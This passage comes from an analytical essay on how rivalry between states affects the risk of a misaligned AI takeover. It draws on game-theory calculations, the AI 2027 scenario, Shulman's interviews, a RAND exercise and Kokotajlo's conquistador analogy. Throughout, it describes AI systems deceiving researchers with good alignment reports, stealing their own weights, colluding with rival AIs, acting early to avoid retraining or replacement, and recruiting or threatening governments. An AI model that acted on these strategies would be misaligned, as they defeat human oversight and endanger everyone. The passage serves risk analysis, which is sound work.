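They illustrate this with an example in which each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their table gives the 2 to the state that holds back alone, but the text makes clear that they mean the reverse.) If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, so a state needs to be only about 11%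 confident that its rival will hold back.

Another example in the same paper best answers the argument. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control. Building is therefore its better choice, even though it is 80% confident that China won't build. It would need to be more than 90% confident for not building to be better.

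The two examples differ in how bad a race is for the states in it. In the second example, a state should race if its own chance of disaster is lower than the chance that its rival builds a system. Even a careful state that accepts that AI is dangerous would meet this condition if it trusted its own engineers more than it trusted the rival's government, as most governments probably would.

Katzke and Futerman could reply that the 10% estimate leaves out the risk of war. If the American project also carried a separate 15% risk of an equally disastrous war, its total risk of disaster would be 23.5%, and holding back would be better. Inspections could also make holding back the better choice by reducing the 20% chance that China builds. The argument that racing is self-defeating therefore depends on these estimates, and officials who want to race are likely to underestimate the risk from their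 own project.

The argument also doesn't hold for a state that wants to dominate others. Katzke and Futerman assume that states seek security, but a government that preferred sole control of superintelligence to a world without it might race even if it were certain its rival would hold back. It would have to want dominance enough to accept the risks of war and loss of control. Roussel and colleagues conclude more cautiously that a halt can serve each state's own interest if the state considers a loss of control bad enough. They believe governments are coming to see it that way, but most of their evidence comes from polls and open letters, which may have little influence on the people who decide.

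### What a delay is worth

A delay, whatever its cause, lowers the risk of takeover within a fixed period if it pushes the first dangerous system past the end of that period. The extra years of safety have some value in themselves. But the delay lowers the eventual risk only if people use the time to make the system less likely to be misaligned, prepare a better defence or agree not to build it.

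In the following illustration, somebody eventually builds a takeover-capable system in every case, and half of takeover attempts succeed. Without a delay, the system has a 40% chance of being misaligned and attempting takeover.

| What happens | M | Eventual risk of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0.40 | 20% |
| Delay without useful safety research | 0.40 | 20% |
| Delay with safety research | 0.30 | 15% |
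| Same research, but a 30% chance that a careless project builds first | 0.42 | 21% |

In the last row, the careless project has a 70% chance of producing a misaligned system that makes an attempt. M is then 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.42, which is slightly higher than without the delay. With these figures, the delay reduces the risk only if the careless project has less than a 25% chance of building first. If the research lowers M only to 0.38, that chance must be below about 6%.

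The value of a delay therefore depends on how much researchers learn during it and how easily development can move elsewhere. In Gan's model, slowing down achieves little if safety knowledge doesn't grow with time. Moving a project secretly should be hard for now, because very large data centres are visible in satellite images. Katzke and Futerman warn that this may change if developers learn to spread training across many sites or find algorithms that need far fewer chips. Developers could also keep making such discoveries during a ban on large training runs, and would then progress faster once the ban ended.

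A leader that chooses to wait can keep its research team and computers working on alignment. Its rival may catch up, but the leader can watch for this and shorten the delay. A victim of sabotage doesn't choose its delay, and it may respond by moving its work to more secret sites, where fewer outsiders can check for faults.

A war over Taiwan would stop more projects at once, including careless ones, and hidden projects would also struggle to get chips. But alignment researchers need chips too, and governments at war would probably want the remaining ones for weapons and intelligence. A five-year delay might therefore produce much less than five years of safety research. If the same governments then resumed AI development, they would probably fear each other more than before the war and have less patience for precautions.

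## How human division could help or hinder a takeover attempt

Human rivalry can strengthen a misaligned AI before it acts openly, because governments that fear each other may build the forces it later uses. During the attempt, the AI may recruit some humans against others, or act while governments argue about who is responsible. But rivalry can also hinder the AI, since countries that fear attack guard their networks and keep their forces under separate command.

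### Armies that stop obeying

Shulman's robot army scenario depends on AI systems having secretly taken over the software people use to control them. He told Patel that humans could already have lost at that point. Researchers would keep receiving good reports about alignment, and people would keep building data centres, factories and robots. The AI systems would have reason to stay hidden, because people could still destroy giant server farms, which are few and easy to identify.

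Distrust between governments affects how quickly people put physical power within the AI's reach. The AI may not need a formal army to take over. Shulman points out that AI would also run the robots in ordinary industry, so countries that raced only for economic growth could end up almost as exposed. This slightly weakens the link between conflict and exposure, since a peaceful world would also want robots for profit. But a peaceful world could build them more slowly and would have less reason to arm them.

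AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes a similar build-up. In September 2027, researchers at a fictional American company, OpenBrain, find signs that their best system, Agent-4, is working against them. A Chinese company, DeepCent, is two months behind. In the scenario's race ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests instead of OpenBrain's.

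In the race ending of AI 2027, a fictional scenario, Agent-5 convinces American commanders during 2028 that China is developing terrifying new weapons, and they put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. Chinese AI systems make the same argument about the United States in Beijing. Both countries set up special zones where AI plans the factories, and by the end of the year the factories are producing a million robots a month. In 2029 the two governments agree to stop the arms race and replace both AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1. The misaligned AIs have already agreed to support each other against humans, and Consensus-1 inherits their goals and kills almost everyone in mid-2030.

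The two countries have therefore made peace by the time of the attack. Their rivalry helped the AIs acquire weapons and factories, and the peace agreement then left Consensus-1 without a rival.

### How much time each scenario allows

Shulman gives few dates, but he thinks people could build the decisive military within months once robots were building most of the robots. In his account, the interval between the first takeover-capable system and its attempt lasts until the AI systems are confident of winning or can't safely wait any longer.

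In AI 2027, the attack comes just over two and a half years after Agent-5 is first used in November 2027. Consensus-1 waits unusually long because its success becomes more certain as it gains power. But people have much less than two and a half years to act, because AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

If that is right, the arms race of 2028 came too late to change who won. The rivalry affected the outcome earlier, when fear of China kept Agent-4 running in the autumn and led to more autonomy for Agent-5 in November. By then China's leader was offering unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause, and OpenBrain's leaders asked the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" Yet in December, Agent-5 still avoided an open coup because people could probably shut it down. Some of its later strength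 must therefore have come from what people built afterward, as in Shulman's scenario.

Shulman expects a comfortable lead to make a country more patient. In AI 2027, the American lead grows from two months to three, and American leaders become more eager to continue. The accounts don't contradict each other, because three months is far less than the year or two Shulman had in mind. But leaders who think they are winning may not want to slow down, however large their lead.

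Both scenarios are stories, so neither is evidence of how often events would go this way. According to the official summary of AI 2027, the AI needed little skill to use the race as an excuse for wider deployment, because humans wanted to deploy it anyway. Even without a Chinese rival, OpenBrain would have had a very profitable product to sell. AI 2027 assumes a single leading American company. By early 2026 several companies seemed to be competing for the lead, so the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two American competitors that are only a month behind. With rivals that close, a company would presumably find it even harder to stop using a suspicious model.

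### Bargaining with human factions

An AI system may be unable to wait for people to build it an army. Shulman thinks it might act early if newer models were about to replace it, or if people might soon discover what it was doing. AI systems might also compete over when to act. An early attempt would depend more on human help, so divisions among humans would matter more.

The AI's best potential partners would be countries that were losing the AI race. If the United States and its allies were ahead, an AI that had escaped their control could offer advanced technology to North Korea, or to a great power such as China or Russia, in return for workers and data centres. It could deliver some benefits immediately to show that the offer was real, and warn that another government would accept if this one refused.

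Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to help an AI build robots, and found it easier to imagine an AI posing as a criminal gang and asking to rent servers. A government that knew it was dealing with an AI would have good reason to refuse, since the AI might later turn on it. But refusing protects a government only if every other possible partner also refuses. A weak state that expected a rival to take the deal might conclude that it would lose either way, and accept in the hope that the AI kept its promises.

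An AI could exploit the same divisions by making threats. Shulman argues that an AI able to kill most people with a biological weapon would have the bargaining power of a nuclear superpower, and governments might hesitate to destroy its data centres. If the AI could spare those who surrendered, each government would have a reason to give in before the others. United governments would face the same threat, but they could at least agree on a response.

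The AI might not need many allies. Shulman says that in the initial invasions of the two Iraq wars, American forces inflicted perhaps a hundred times as many losses as they suffered, largely because their weapons were better at hitting targets. Better targeting and intelligence from an AI could similarly make a small ally too dangerous to attack. He doesn't think any of these advantages is decisive alone, and he notes that people are fairly resistant to propaganda.

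In AI 2027, the American government plans for a rogue AI, and its intelligence agencies worry most that the AI will escape and ally with a foreign adversary for protection. Officials and OpenBrain agree on an emergency shutdown system for data centres, but nobody is sure how to prevent such an alliance.

### Warnings from a rival

Distrust could also slow governments' response at the start of an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior American security officials. In the exercise, a massive cyberattack hits the United States and the government struggles to identify the attacker. About a week later in game time, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible and are spreading through networks worldwide.

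The players preferred incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. An AI that made its attack look Chinese might therefore gain several days while the two countries best placed to stop it prepared to fight each other. But many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once AI agents had spread that widely. Better relations with China would not have helped much at that stage. All the players represented the United States, so the exercise can't show whether Beijing would believe an American warning.

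A simple calculation shows how much distrust can weaken a warning. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that a dangerous AI has escaped, and another government then urges it to shut down its data centres. If an AI had escaped, the other government would send this warning 90% of the time. If no AI had escaped, a friendly government might still send it 1% of the time by mistake, while a rival might send it 20% of the time, hoping to slow its competitor down. After the warning, the first government should put the chance of an escape at about 83% if the sender is friendly, but only about 19% if the sender is a rival.

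In this illustrative example, a warning from the friend raises the estimated chance that an AI has escaped from 5% to about 83%, while the same warning from the rival raises it only to about 19%. A 19% chance should still alarm anyone, but shutting down data centres would be very expensive, and a leader who wanted to wait for more evidence could justify waiting more easily at 19% than at 83%.

### Three small conquering forces

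Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that a small force can sometimes conquer a much larger society without overwhelmingly better technology. He wanted to rebut the view that an AI would need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined. His three examples date from the early sixteenth century, and in each the invaders depended on local allies.

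Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people. Cortés recruited allies who resented Aztec rule, entered the capital, Tenochtitlán, and took the emperor hostage. In 1520 an uprising forced him out, and he took refuge in Tlaxcala, a city that was already considering rebellion. When he launched his final assault on the capital in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied local warriors. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region.

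Francisco Pizarro arrived in the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. A plague was spreading, and the emperor had just defeated his brother in a civil war. Pizarro captured the emperor in an ambush and gave orders through him, then murdered him and took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of some Inca generals. The Spanish did not secure their rule until 1572.

Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, usually had about a thousand European soldiers. By 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean under a plan drawn up in 1506. He exploited local conflicts to find allies, but neither plague nor civil war contributed to his success. He had somewhat better ships and armour than his enemies, but in several battles they had more cannons.

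Kokotajlo attributes these victories to better technology combined with better strategy and diplomacy, which the invaders had learned from earlier conquests. They won without being united. Cortés was acting illegally, and the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and added the survivors to his army. Pizarro's men later fought a civil war. Kokotajlo concludes that AI systems might also conquer the world while competing with each other. He is astonished that the Spanish could exploit local divisions without the locals exploiting Spanish ones, and he offers only a weak explanation, that the Spanish were presumably united in the ways that mattered.

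### Disease and local politics

Critics, including Matthew Barnett, objected that Europeans succeeded in the Americas mainly because people there had no immunity to European diseases. Kokotajlo responded by limiting his claim to "times of chaos & disruption". He later withdrew this caveat, saying that he had read three long history books and that his original claims were correct.

Kokotajlo and Barnett disagreed partly about what mass death does to a state. Kokotajlo argued that even if disease had cut the Aztecs' strength by 90%, they would still have been far stronger on paper than Cortés. Barnett thought that a society that lost so many people would also lose its chain of command, so its strength would fall by much more than 90%. On Barnett's view, an AI planning a takeover would learn more from the epidemics than from Cortés's diplomacy.

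The order of events in Mexico supports Kokotajlo's view that alliances were important. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, he recorded his expectations before reading a long nineteenth-century history of both American conquests, then scored them himself. According to that history, Cortés had effectively ruled Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived, and the disease also killed many of his allies in Tlaxcala. Kokotajlo judged that Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of winning without the disease, and possibly more than 50%, which is a wide range.

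Peru is harder to interpret because the epidemic helped start the civil war that divided the Incas. Afonso's conquests had no such help from disease, but he aimed only to take and hold ports, so we can learn less from his case about how an outsider could come to rule a whole society.

A reader who replied to the predictions objected to relying on such an old history and recommended more recent work, including Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* and Sharman's *Empires of the Weak*. The reader argued that Cortés and Pizarro brought down fairly new and very unpopular empires with local help, and that Spain did not control most people in the region until much later. The Portuguese took some disputed territory on the edges of India and achieved little in Japan or China.

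Division plays an even larger role in these histories than in Kokotajlo's account. A comment on Kokotajlo in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* cites Restall's point that hostile local peoples were already seeking allies against each other, especially against the strongest power in their area. The Tlaxcalans used the Spanish against the Aztecs as much as the Spanish used them, and they were treated better than other peoples after the conquest. The comment also notes that the last native rebellion against European control in Mexico ended in 1933.

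Kokotajlo replies that a people has in effect lost once it has no realistic opportunity left to expel the invaders, and that this date matters rather than the date of complete control. The worst consequences may take another century to arrive. AI 2027 applies the same idea when it places the end of humanity's chances in 2027, long before Consensus-1 attacks anyone.

### What the conquests can show about AI

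The conquests show that an invader can win by adding allies one victory at a time, without ever being stronger than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo describes military takeover as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey. An AI takeover of this kind might begin as a war between humans with AI advisers and humans without them, and end with the advisers controlling the winning side. An AI strong enough to defeat everyone at once wouldn't need this method, but a weaker one might.

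We can't estimate how likely this is from three successes alone. Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen other expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. Cortés and Pizarro nearly ended the same way. Many AI systems might likewise fail before one succeeded, and each failure would serve as a warning, provided it didn't do too much damage.

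The Incas knew nothing about the fall of the Aztecs, whereas Pizarro had interviewed Cortés before he set out. The Japanese government was better informed when Commodore Perry's American fleet came to force Japan open in the 1850s. It had followed foreign affairs for years and knew from the Dutch that he was coming. Japan kept its independence, though greater unity or a less rapacious invader may explain this better than its advance warning. Modern governments could learn about an AI attack on another country within hours, but they would lose this advantage if rivals hid such incidents from each other.

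An AI also differs from the conquistadors in ways that could make it weaker or more dangerous. It would depend, at least at first, on data centres and power stations that people can turn off. No AI has ever conquered a planet, so it would have to use intelligence to make up for lacking the experience that helped the Spanish. But the Spanish wanted living subjects to work for them, and Patel observed that this gives an invader a reason to spare the population. An AI with enough robots would lack that reason, so its human allies could expect a worse fate than the Tlaxcalans'.

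### Defences that rivals build against each other

Countries that fear each other already prepare for some of what a hostile AI might do. In AI 2027, China leaves chips at poorly protected sites out of its national project because it fears American cyberattacks. The RAND players wanted secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure, which would help against any attacker. Governments may find it easier to raise money for such defenses by pointing to a foreign army than to an AI that doesn't yet exist.

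Rivalry also leads states to disperse their forces. Shulman mentions that India and Pakistan move their nuclear weapons around because of the threat of a sudden strike. Dispersed weapons would be harder for an AI to seize or destroy, although Shulman thinks it might use sensor data to locate them.

But independent nuclear forces might not deter a misaligned AI, because it may not care whether individual copies of itself survive. Shulman thinks it might even start a mutually destructive war on purpose if it had hidden facilities from which it could rebuild an industrial economy. With today's technology such facilities would have to be enormous, so nuclear deterrence might still work in the early years.

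Defences against foreigners can also leave a company exposed to a threat from inside. OpenBrain puts Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity partly because the danger of Chinese infiltration is so great. Its earlier security checks had pushed out employees sympathetic to AI safety because the company feared they might become whistleblowers. OpenBrain is now better protected against Chinese spies, but its most dangerous system controls that protection, and fewer of the remaining staff are likely to object.

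Rivals have a good reason to look for faults in each other's AI. When news of Agent-4's misalignment leaks, China and Russia join European leaders, India and Israel in demanding a pause. Chinese researchers also present their own case that AI is misaligned, which genuinely frightens China's leader. The Americans carry on. They could easily dismiss such warnings as an attempt to catch up, which would be partly true in China's case.

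A rival's AI might detect a takeover attempt better than the rival's government would, but a second AI project protects people only if at least one of the systems is aligned. In AI 2027, only the Chinese system, DeepCent-2, understands what the American system, Agent-5, is doing, because it would do the same in Agent-5's position. But DeepCent-2 is also misaligned, so it makes a deal with Agent-5 instead of raising the alarm. In the scenario's other ending, the American company OpenBrain slows down and builds a system that obeys a small committee. China's AI is still misaligned, but the American one is stronger, and the two agree that China's AI will cooperate in return for resources in deep space.

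### One partner or every army

A divided world gives an AI more potential partners but may also give it more separate opponents. Which matters more depends on what the AI needs to win. The table compares a single world authority with five independent governments, using made-up probabilities.

| What the AI needs | One authority | Five independent governments |
|---|---|---|
| One willing partner, with a 20% chance of persuading each | 20% | 67% |
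| Control of every military, with an 80% chance of subverting each | 80% | 33% |

In the first row, all five governments refuse with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the AI finds a partner about 67% of the time. In the second row, the AI must succeed five times, so its chance of winning is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Division more than triples the AI's chances in the first row and cuts them by more than half in the second.

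An early attempt by a fairly weak AI looks more like the first case, because one country's data centres and protection might be enough for it to survive and grow. An AI that must disarm everyone before anyone can retaliate is in the second case. The same AI could move from the first case to the second by using a single ally to become strong enough to attack the rest.

The second row also assumes that the five militaries are independent. If they all ran the same software, one hidden flaw might let the AI into all of them, and its chance would move back towards 80%. Shulman's scenario goes further and supposes that AI has subverted every AI system in the world. Hostile states should have more distinct systems because they are less likely to buy each other's software, but they may steal it. In AI 2027, China steals the weights of Agent-2, an ancestor of Agent-4, and continues training from them,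 so the rival projects share an origin.

The Spanish conquests fit this pattern. The Aztecs and Incas each had an emperor the invaders could capture, and the Incas kept obeying theirs after Pizarro captured him. Both empires also had discontented subjects or rival factions the invaders could recruit. The Maya were already more fragmented, and the reader who criticised Kokotajlo's sources thinks this made them more resilient, because no single victory could conquer them all. Fragmentation might not help people as much after an AI takeover. Shulman expects an AI that controls the skies and has access to billions of phones and cameras to suppress an insurgency far more easily than American forces could in Vietnam or Afghanistan.

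Most of the protection in a divided world comes from keeping systems separate, which countries can do without being enemies. Hostility gives them a stronger motive to pay for separate systems, but it also makes them more willing to automate their armies and less likely to believe each other. Britain and France, for example, are allies with separate nuclear forces, and neither would have much reason to treat an urgent warning from the other as a trick.

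## Why a fast takeover might make human division irrelevant

An AI might be so much stronger than humans that it would win whether or not they were united. If so, the allies, delays and false accusations that human rivalry makes possible would hardly change the result. The claim that human division is irrelevant is most plausible when applied to the takeover attempt itself.

### Who makes the claim

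Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI come close to arguing that human division would be irrelevant in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Kraus's (2025) review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, they compare a battle between humanity and a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that humanity "has essentially already lost" once it has a rogue superintelligence as an opponent. *AI can win a conflict against us* similarly argues that chimpanzees would lose to humans even if they all banded together.

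These passages concern what a united humanity could do, and they leave readers to infer that unity would not help. Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage supports the same inference, because an advantage big enough to dominate the whole world is big enough to defeat everyone in it together. The full argument is therefore a reconstruction:

1. A misaligned AI gains a decisive strategic advantage before humans can organise a response.
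2. This advantage is enough to defeat humans even if they are united.
3. Human division therefore adds almost nothing to the AI's chance of success.

Some people think even a united humanity could lose to AI systems no smarter than people. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky thinks we would be in trouble if systems with human-like research and planning abilities coordinated to overthrow humanity, partly because the computers that trained one such system might be able to run hundreds of millions of copies of it. He also doubts that a balance of power between companies and governments would protect anyone if their AIs were willing to work together against humans. This is close to saying that human division is irrelevant, but his argument depends on the AIs being united and not on how fast they act.

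### How much division adds at different strengths

An S-shaped curve shows why division might stop mattering. Let x be the AI's advantage over a united humanity, in arbitrary units, and let its chance of success be

T = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718 and has nothing to do with enmity. At x = 0 the two sides are evenly matched and T is 50%. Each further unit multiplies the AI's odds of winning by about 2.7. Suppose that human division is worth one unit to the AI:

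| AI's position against a united humanity | T if humans are united | T if humans are divided |
|---|---|---|
| Five units behind | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Two units behind | 12% | 27% |
| Level | 50% | 73% |
| Two units ahead | 88% | 95% |
| Five units ahead | 99.3% | 99.8% |

This curve is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real one or knows how many units human division is worth. But on any curve of this shape, division matters most when the two sides are closely matched, because an AI that is far behind will probably lose even if humans are divided, and one that is far ahead will probably win even if they aren't.

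The one-unit figure matters much more for a weak AI than for a strong one. If division were worth five units, it would raise the chance of success from 0.7% to 50% for an AI that was five units behind. An AI that was already five units ahead would have a 99.3% chance without it, so division could add at most 0.7 percentage points. The irrelevance claim can therefore be true of a very strong AI however badly governments get along.

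Against an AI five units ahead, a united humanity survives about one attempt in 150, and a divided one about one in 400. Unity makes survival 2.7 times as likely, but survival is so unlikely either way that this hardly affects the total risk.

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, reaches a similar view from the study of war. He doesn't think models of strategic conflict apply to people who step on anthills, because the people lose almost nothing in the conflict. An AI far stronger than humans would be in the same position. He thinks such models do apply to a wide middle range of AI capability, in which AI systems are roughly as powerful as humans and face difficult choices about how to deal with us. *AI can win a conflict against us* likewise suggests that an AI at about our level might make deals or trades.

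The irrelevance claim therefore depends on how long AI stays in that middle range. In a comment on *The Problem*, a post that sets out MIRI's case, a reader objects that the case relies on a very fast takeoff. The reader thinks the likelihood of a takeover would be much more complicated to judge if people had three years to work with near-human AI before it became obviously superintelligent. Those years could fall near parity on the curve, where human division matters most.

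### Speed without strength

Human division can itself make a takeover too fast to stop, although people usually argue from a takeover's speed that division would be irrelevant. Suppose an AI needs 30 days to complete a takeover, and governments could stop it by shutting down the world's large data centres. United governments would need 20 days to agree on the shutdown and carry it out, while divided governments would need 60. The takeover would therefore succeed only if governments were divided. Someone who looked only at the divided case would see a takeover that finished before anyone could respond, and might wrongly conclude that it was too fast for division to matter.

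If the takeover needed only one day, both responses would come too late and division would be irrelevant, even if the AI was not overwhelmingly strong. But governments that had agreed on a shutdown procedure and practised it might be able to respond together in an hour instead of 20 days, and governments that trust each other are more likely to have prepared in this way.

A story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book shows how human conflict can give an AI time. In Kraus's summary, an AI called Sable secretly steals its own weights, runs an unmonitored copy of itself, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. It improves itself into a true superintelligence only after that. Intelligence agencies detect some of its cyberattacks but always blame human hackers. The pandemic lasts for years, and nobody suspects that an AI caused it.

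Sable's takeover is fast in the sense used here, because people never organise a response, but it does not happen in a short time. Sable also needs people to keep misunderstanding what is happening before it is superintelligent. They misunderstand partly because many hostile humans already break into computers. With less human conflict, the agencies would have had fewer other suspects.

Kraus finds much of this implausible. He thinks someone would probably suspect an AI, given that Sable can already solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics. He also points out that by then society may have lived through AI-related job losses, fraud and bioterrorism and be much more alert. If he is right, people might start responding while Sable is still only moderately superhuman. The outcome could then depend partly on whether rival governments believe each other.

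Sotala argued that an AI can also become overwhelmingly strong without a fast takeoff. Rival groups would then have years in which to strengthen it, for instance by giving it automated militaries. By the time the AI attempted a takeover, human unity might no longer help, even though it would have helped two years earlier.

### Whether a united humanity would lose

Yudkowsky and Soares give several reasons for thinking humans would lose to a superintelligence. The switches in computer chips work far faster than neurons, so a machine could in principle think thousands of times faster than a person. It could also copy itself in minutes and remember far more. Above all, it could use science that humans haven't discovered yet, so we can't list the weapons or strategies we would have to defend against.

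Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power. People could have made Sable's task harder at every obstacle it overcomes. Better security might have stopped it from stealing its weights, and biology laboratories could have guarded their equipment more carefully. Cheap language models could continuously check an AI's memory and messages for signs of malice.

Kraus also doubts that a superintelligence could invent new weapons as quickly as the story requires. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to rely on simulations, extract far more from existing data than humans do, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. It could also build its devices with large safety margins, so they would work despite gaps in its knowledge. Kraus accepts that these methods could greatly speed up research, but he thinks that inventing microscopic self-replicating factories, as Sable does, might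 still be very difficult, especially for an AI that was only moderately superhuman.

Nuclear weapons raise the same disagreement. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear forces even from a superintelligence trying to neutralise them. But Rendall and colleagues also suggest that humans speculating about this may be like gorillas wondering how people might defeat them. That comparison is a reason to distrust confident predictions, including that the AI would win.

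A united humanity might also have AI systems on its side. Kraus thinks there could be billions of highly competent AI agents by the time a full superintelligence appears, and many of them might resist a takeover by any single agent. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to steer these agents well enough to keep them loyal, so the agents might conspire with each other and leave humans out. Kraus answers that alignment may be easier than they think, and that it needn't be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. If he is right, unity could help more than it would if humans had no AI allies, because rival governments might not let their AI systems share what they learned about a dangerous one.

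A united humanity would probably lose to a mature superintelligence that had its own factories and plenty of time. It is much less clear that humanity would lose to the first takeover-capable system. A system counts as takeover-capable if it has a serious chance of success, which could mean 30% or 60%. If AI capabilities rise in small steps, the first such system will probably have a middling chance of success.

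The claim that human division is irrelevant therefore requires AI to jump from systems that have almost no chance of taking over to systems that almost can't lose. Kraus notes that Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear why they expect such a clean break between AI that people can safely study and AI powerful enough to be a point of no return. He guesses that they may be thinking of how human intelligence shot past that of chimpanzees once our brains had grown several times larger. An intelligence explosion could cause such a jump, but nobody knows whether it would.

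### Attempts before victory is certain

Even if AI capability rose gradually, there might not be a close fight, because an AI about as powerful as humanity could wait until it was stronger. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that people could defeat at the last moment. By the time it attacked, it would be so far ahead that human division would not matter.

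But an AI may not be able to wait, as Shulman noted. *Preparing for a warning shot* points out that developers frequently retrain and replace their models. A model that expects its values to change before it is strong enough to take over may therefore try something partial or clumsy while it still has its current values. So the post questions an older view, which it associates with Yudkowsky and Bostrom, that a takeover would come without warning.

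Goldstein describes another reason for acting early, drawn from wars between states. When one side is becoming more powerful, the other may attack before the balance shifts. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of winning a war now and a 95% chance in a year, and that a war would destroy a fifth of the disputed resources. If humans fight now, they can expect to get 40% of the original total (0.5 × 0.8). A year later, the AI could expect 76% from a war (0.95 × 0.8), so it would not accept a deal that left humans more than 24%. The AI could promise today to be more generous, but humans would have no reason to believe it. They may therefore attack now, and an AI that expects this may attack first.

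In this example, both sides have a reason to fight while the AI still has only an even chance. Human unity could make the fight start sooner, because a united humanity would be better able to attack preventively, which would make waiting riskier for the AI. Rendall and colleagues similarly think that the only chance to stop a determined superintelligence would be before it became superintelligent.

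How long an AI should wait depends on how dangerous waiting is. To extend the earlier illustration, suppose that an AI starts three units behind a united humanity and gains one unit every month. Each month it waits, there is a fixed risk that people discover or replace it, which ends its chances. It attacks once waiting another month would do it more harm than good. If humans are divided, it starts only two units behind.

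| Monthly risk of discovery or replacement | Chance of success when it attacks | Overall chance, humans united | Overall chance, humans divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 92% | 93% |
| 10% | 88% | 52% | 58% |
| 40% | 50% | 11% | 18% |

In the middle row, the AI has an 88% chance of success once it is two units ahead. Waiting another month would raise this to 95%, but the 10% risk of losing its opportunity in the meantime would reduce its overall chance to 86%, so it attacks. If humans are united, the AI needs five months to gain this lead and has a 59% chance of surviving that long. If they are divided, it needs four months and has a 66% chance.

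The AI has the same chance of success on the day it attacks whether humans are united or divided, because it waits until it has the same advantage. Division helps by shortening the time the AI has to stay hidden. This raises its overall chance of success by only about one percentage point when hiding is safe, so Yudkowsky and Soares's reply works well in that case, but by six or seven points when hiding is risky. The calculation assumes that division doesn't change the risk of discovery, although in reality division could raise or lower that risk.

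The argument also assumes that the AI judges its own strength correctly. In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, titotal (2024) complains that people who study existential risk almost always focus on the best possible AI and ignore mediocre or buggy systems. titotal argues that these faulty systems could guarantee warning shots, meaning harmful but survivable events that alert people to the danger. If ten misaligned systems each had an independent 10% chance of mistakenly attacking too soon, the chance that at least one would do so is about 65%. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this, since they also expect any warning to come from a much less intelligent AI.

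Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would learn the right lesson from an AI disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might blame bad people and say that the companies needed to hurry to build better defences. Covid-19 is their example of a wasted warning. Researchers still dispute whether the pandemic began with a laboratory leak, but Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a small chance of this should have been enough to end experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Most of that research continued, and they suggest the issue may now be harder to deal with because it has become more political.

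In August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares described the world's response to the warnings so far as little more than a shrug. The response to the 2026 Hugging Face attack was stronger, since it included pauses in training, but it produced no limit on the speed of development. A failed takeover attempt would presumably alarm people more, but rival governments might still keep what they learned from it to themselves.

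### When the claim holds

Human division makes almost no difference to the outcome if the AI would almost certainly defeat a united humanity that had prepared as well as it could, and if the AI became that strong without help from human rivalry. A system that went from harmless to overwhelming within days would meet both conditions. A slower-developing system might also meet them if it could hide safely and gain its strength from ordinary commercial use that would have happened even in a peaceful world.

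Speed alone guarantees neither condition. Nobody can be sure in advance that both will hold, and even a small doubt makes division matter. Suppose someone is 90% confident that the AI will be five units ahead of a united humanity when it attacks, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it will only be level, perhaps because it had to act early. If division again shifts the balance one unit in the AI's favor, it raises the AI's overall chance of success by about 2.7 percentage points. More than four-fifths of that increase comes from the 10% case.

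## Whether that argument also covers how the system was built

If an AI is certain to win once it attacks, T is 1, and the risk P = B × M × T becomes B × M. B is the chance that someone builds a takeover-capable system, and M is the chance that the system is misaligned and able to make an attempt. Rivalry may still change both B and M.

Someone who falls from a tenth-floor window will almost certainly die, however quickly the ambulance comes. If anything, that makes window locks more important.

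Kraus's review in Lawfare keeps these issues apart. It asks how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. Being sure that the AI would succeed doesn't settle how hard alignment is or what happens beforehand. Anyone who thinks conflict is irrelevant from beginning to end must therefore add a premise about how people build AI. There are four obvious candidates:

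- Alignment fails however careful the builders are.
- Alignment succeeds even when the builders rush.
- Commercial competition would cause the same haste without any hostility between states.
- Someone will build the systems anyway, at much the same time.

### If alignment fails however careful the builders are

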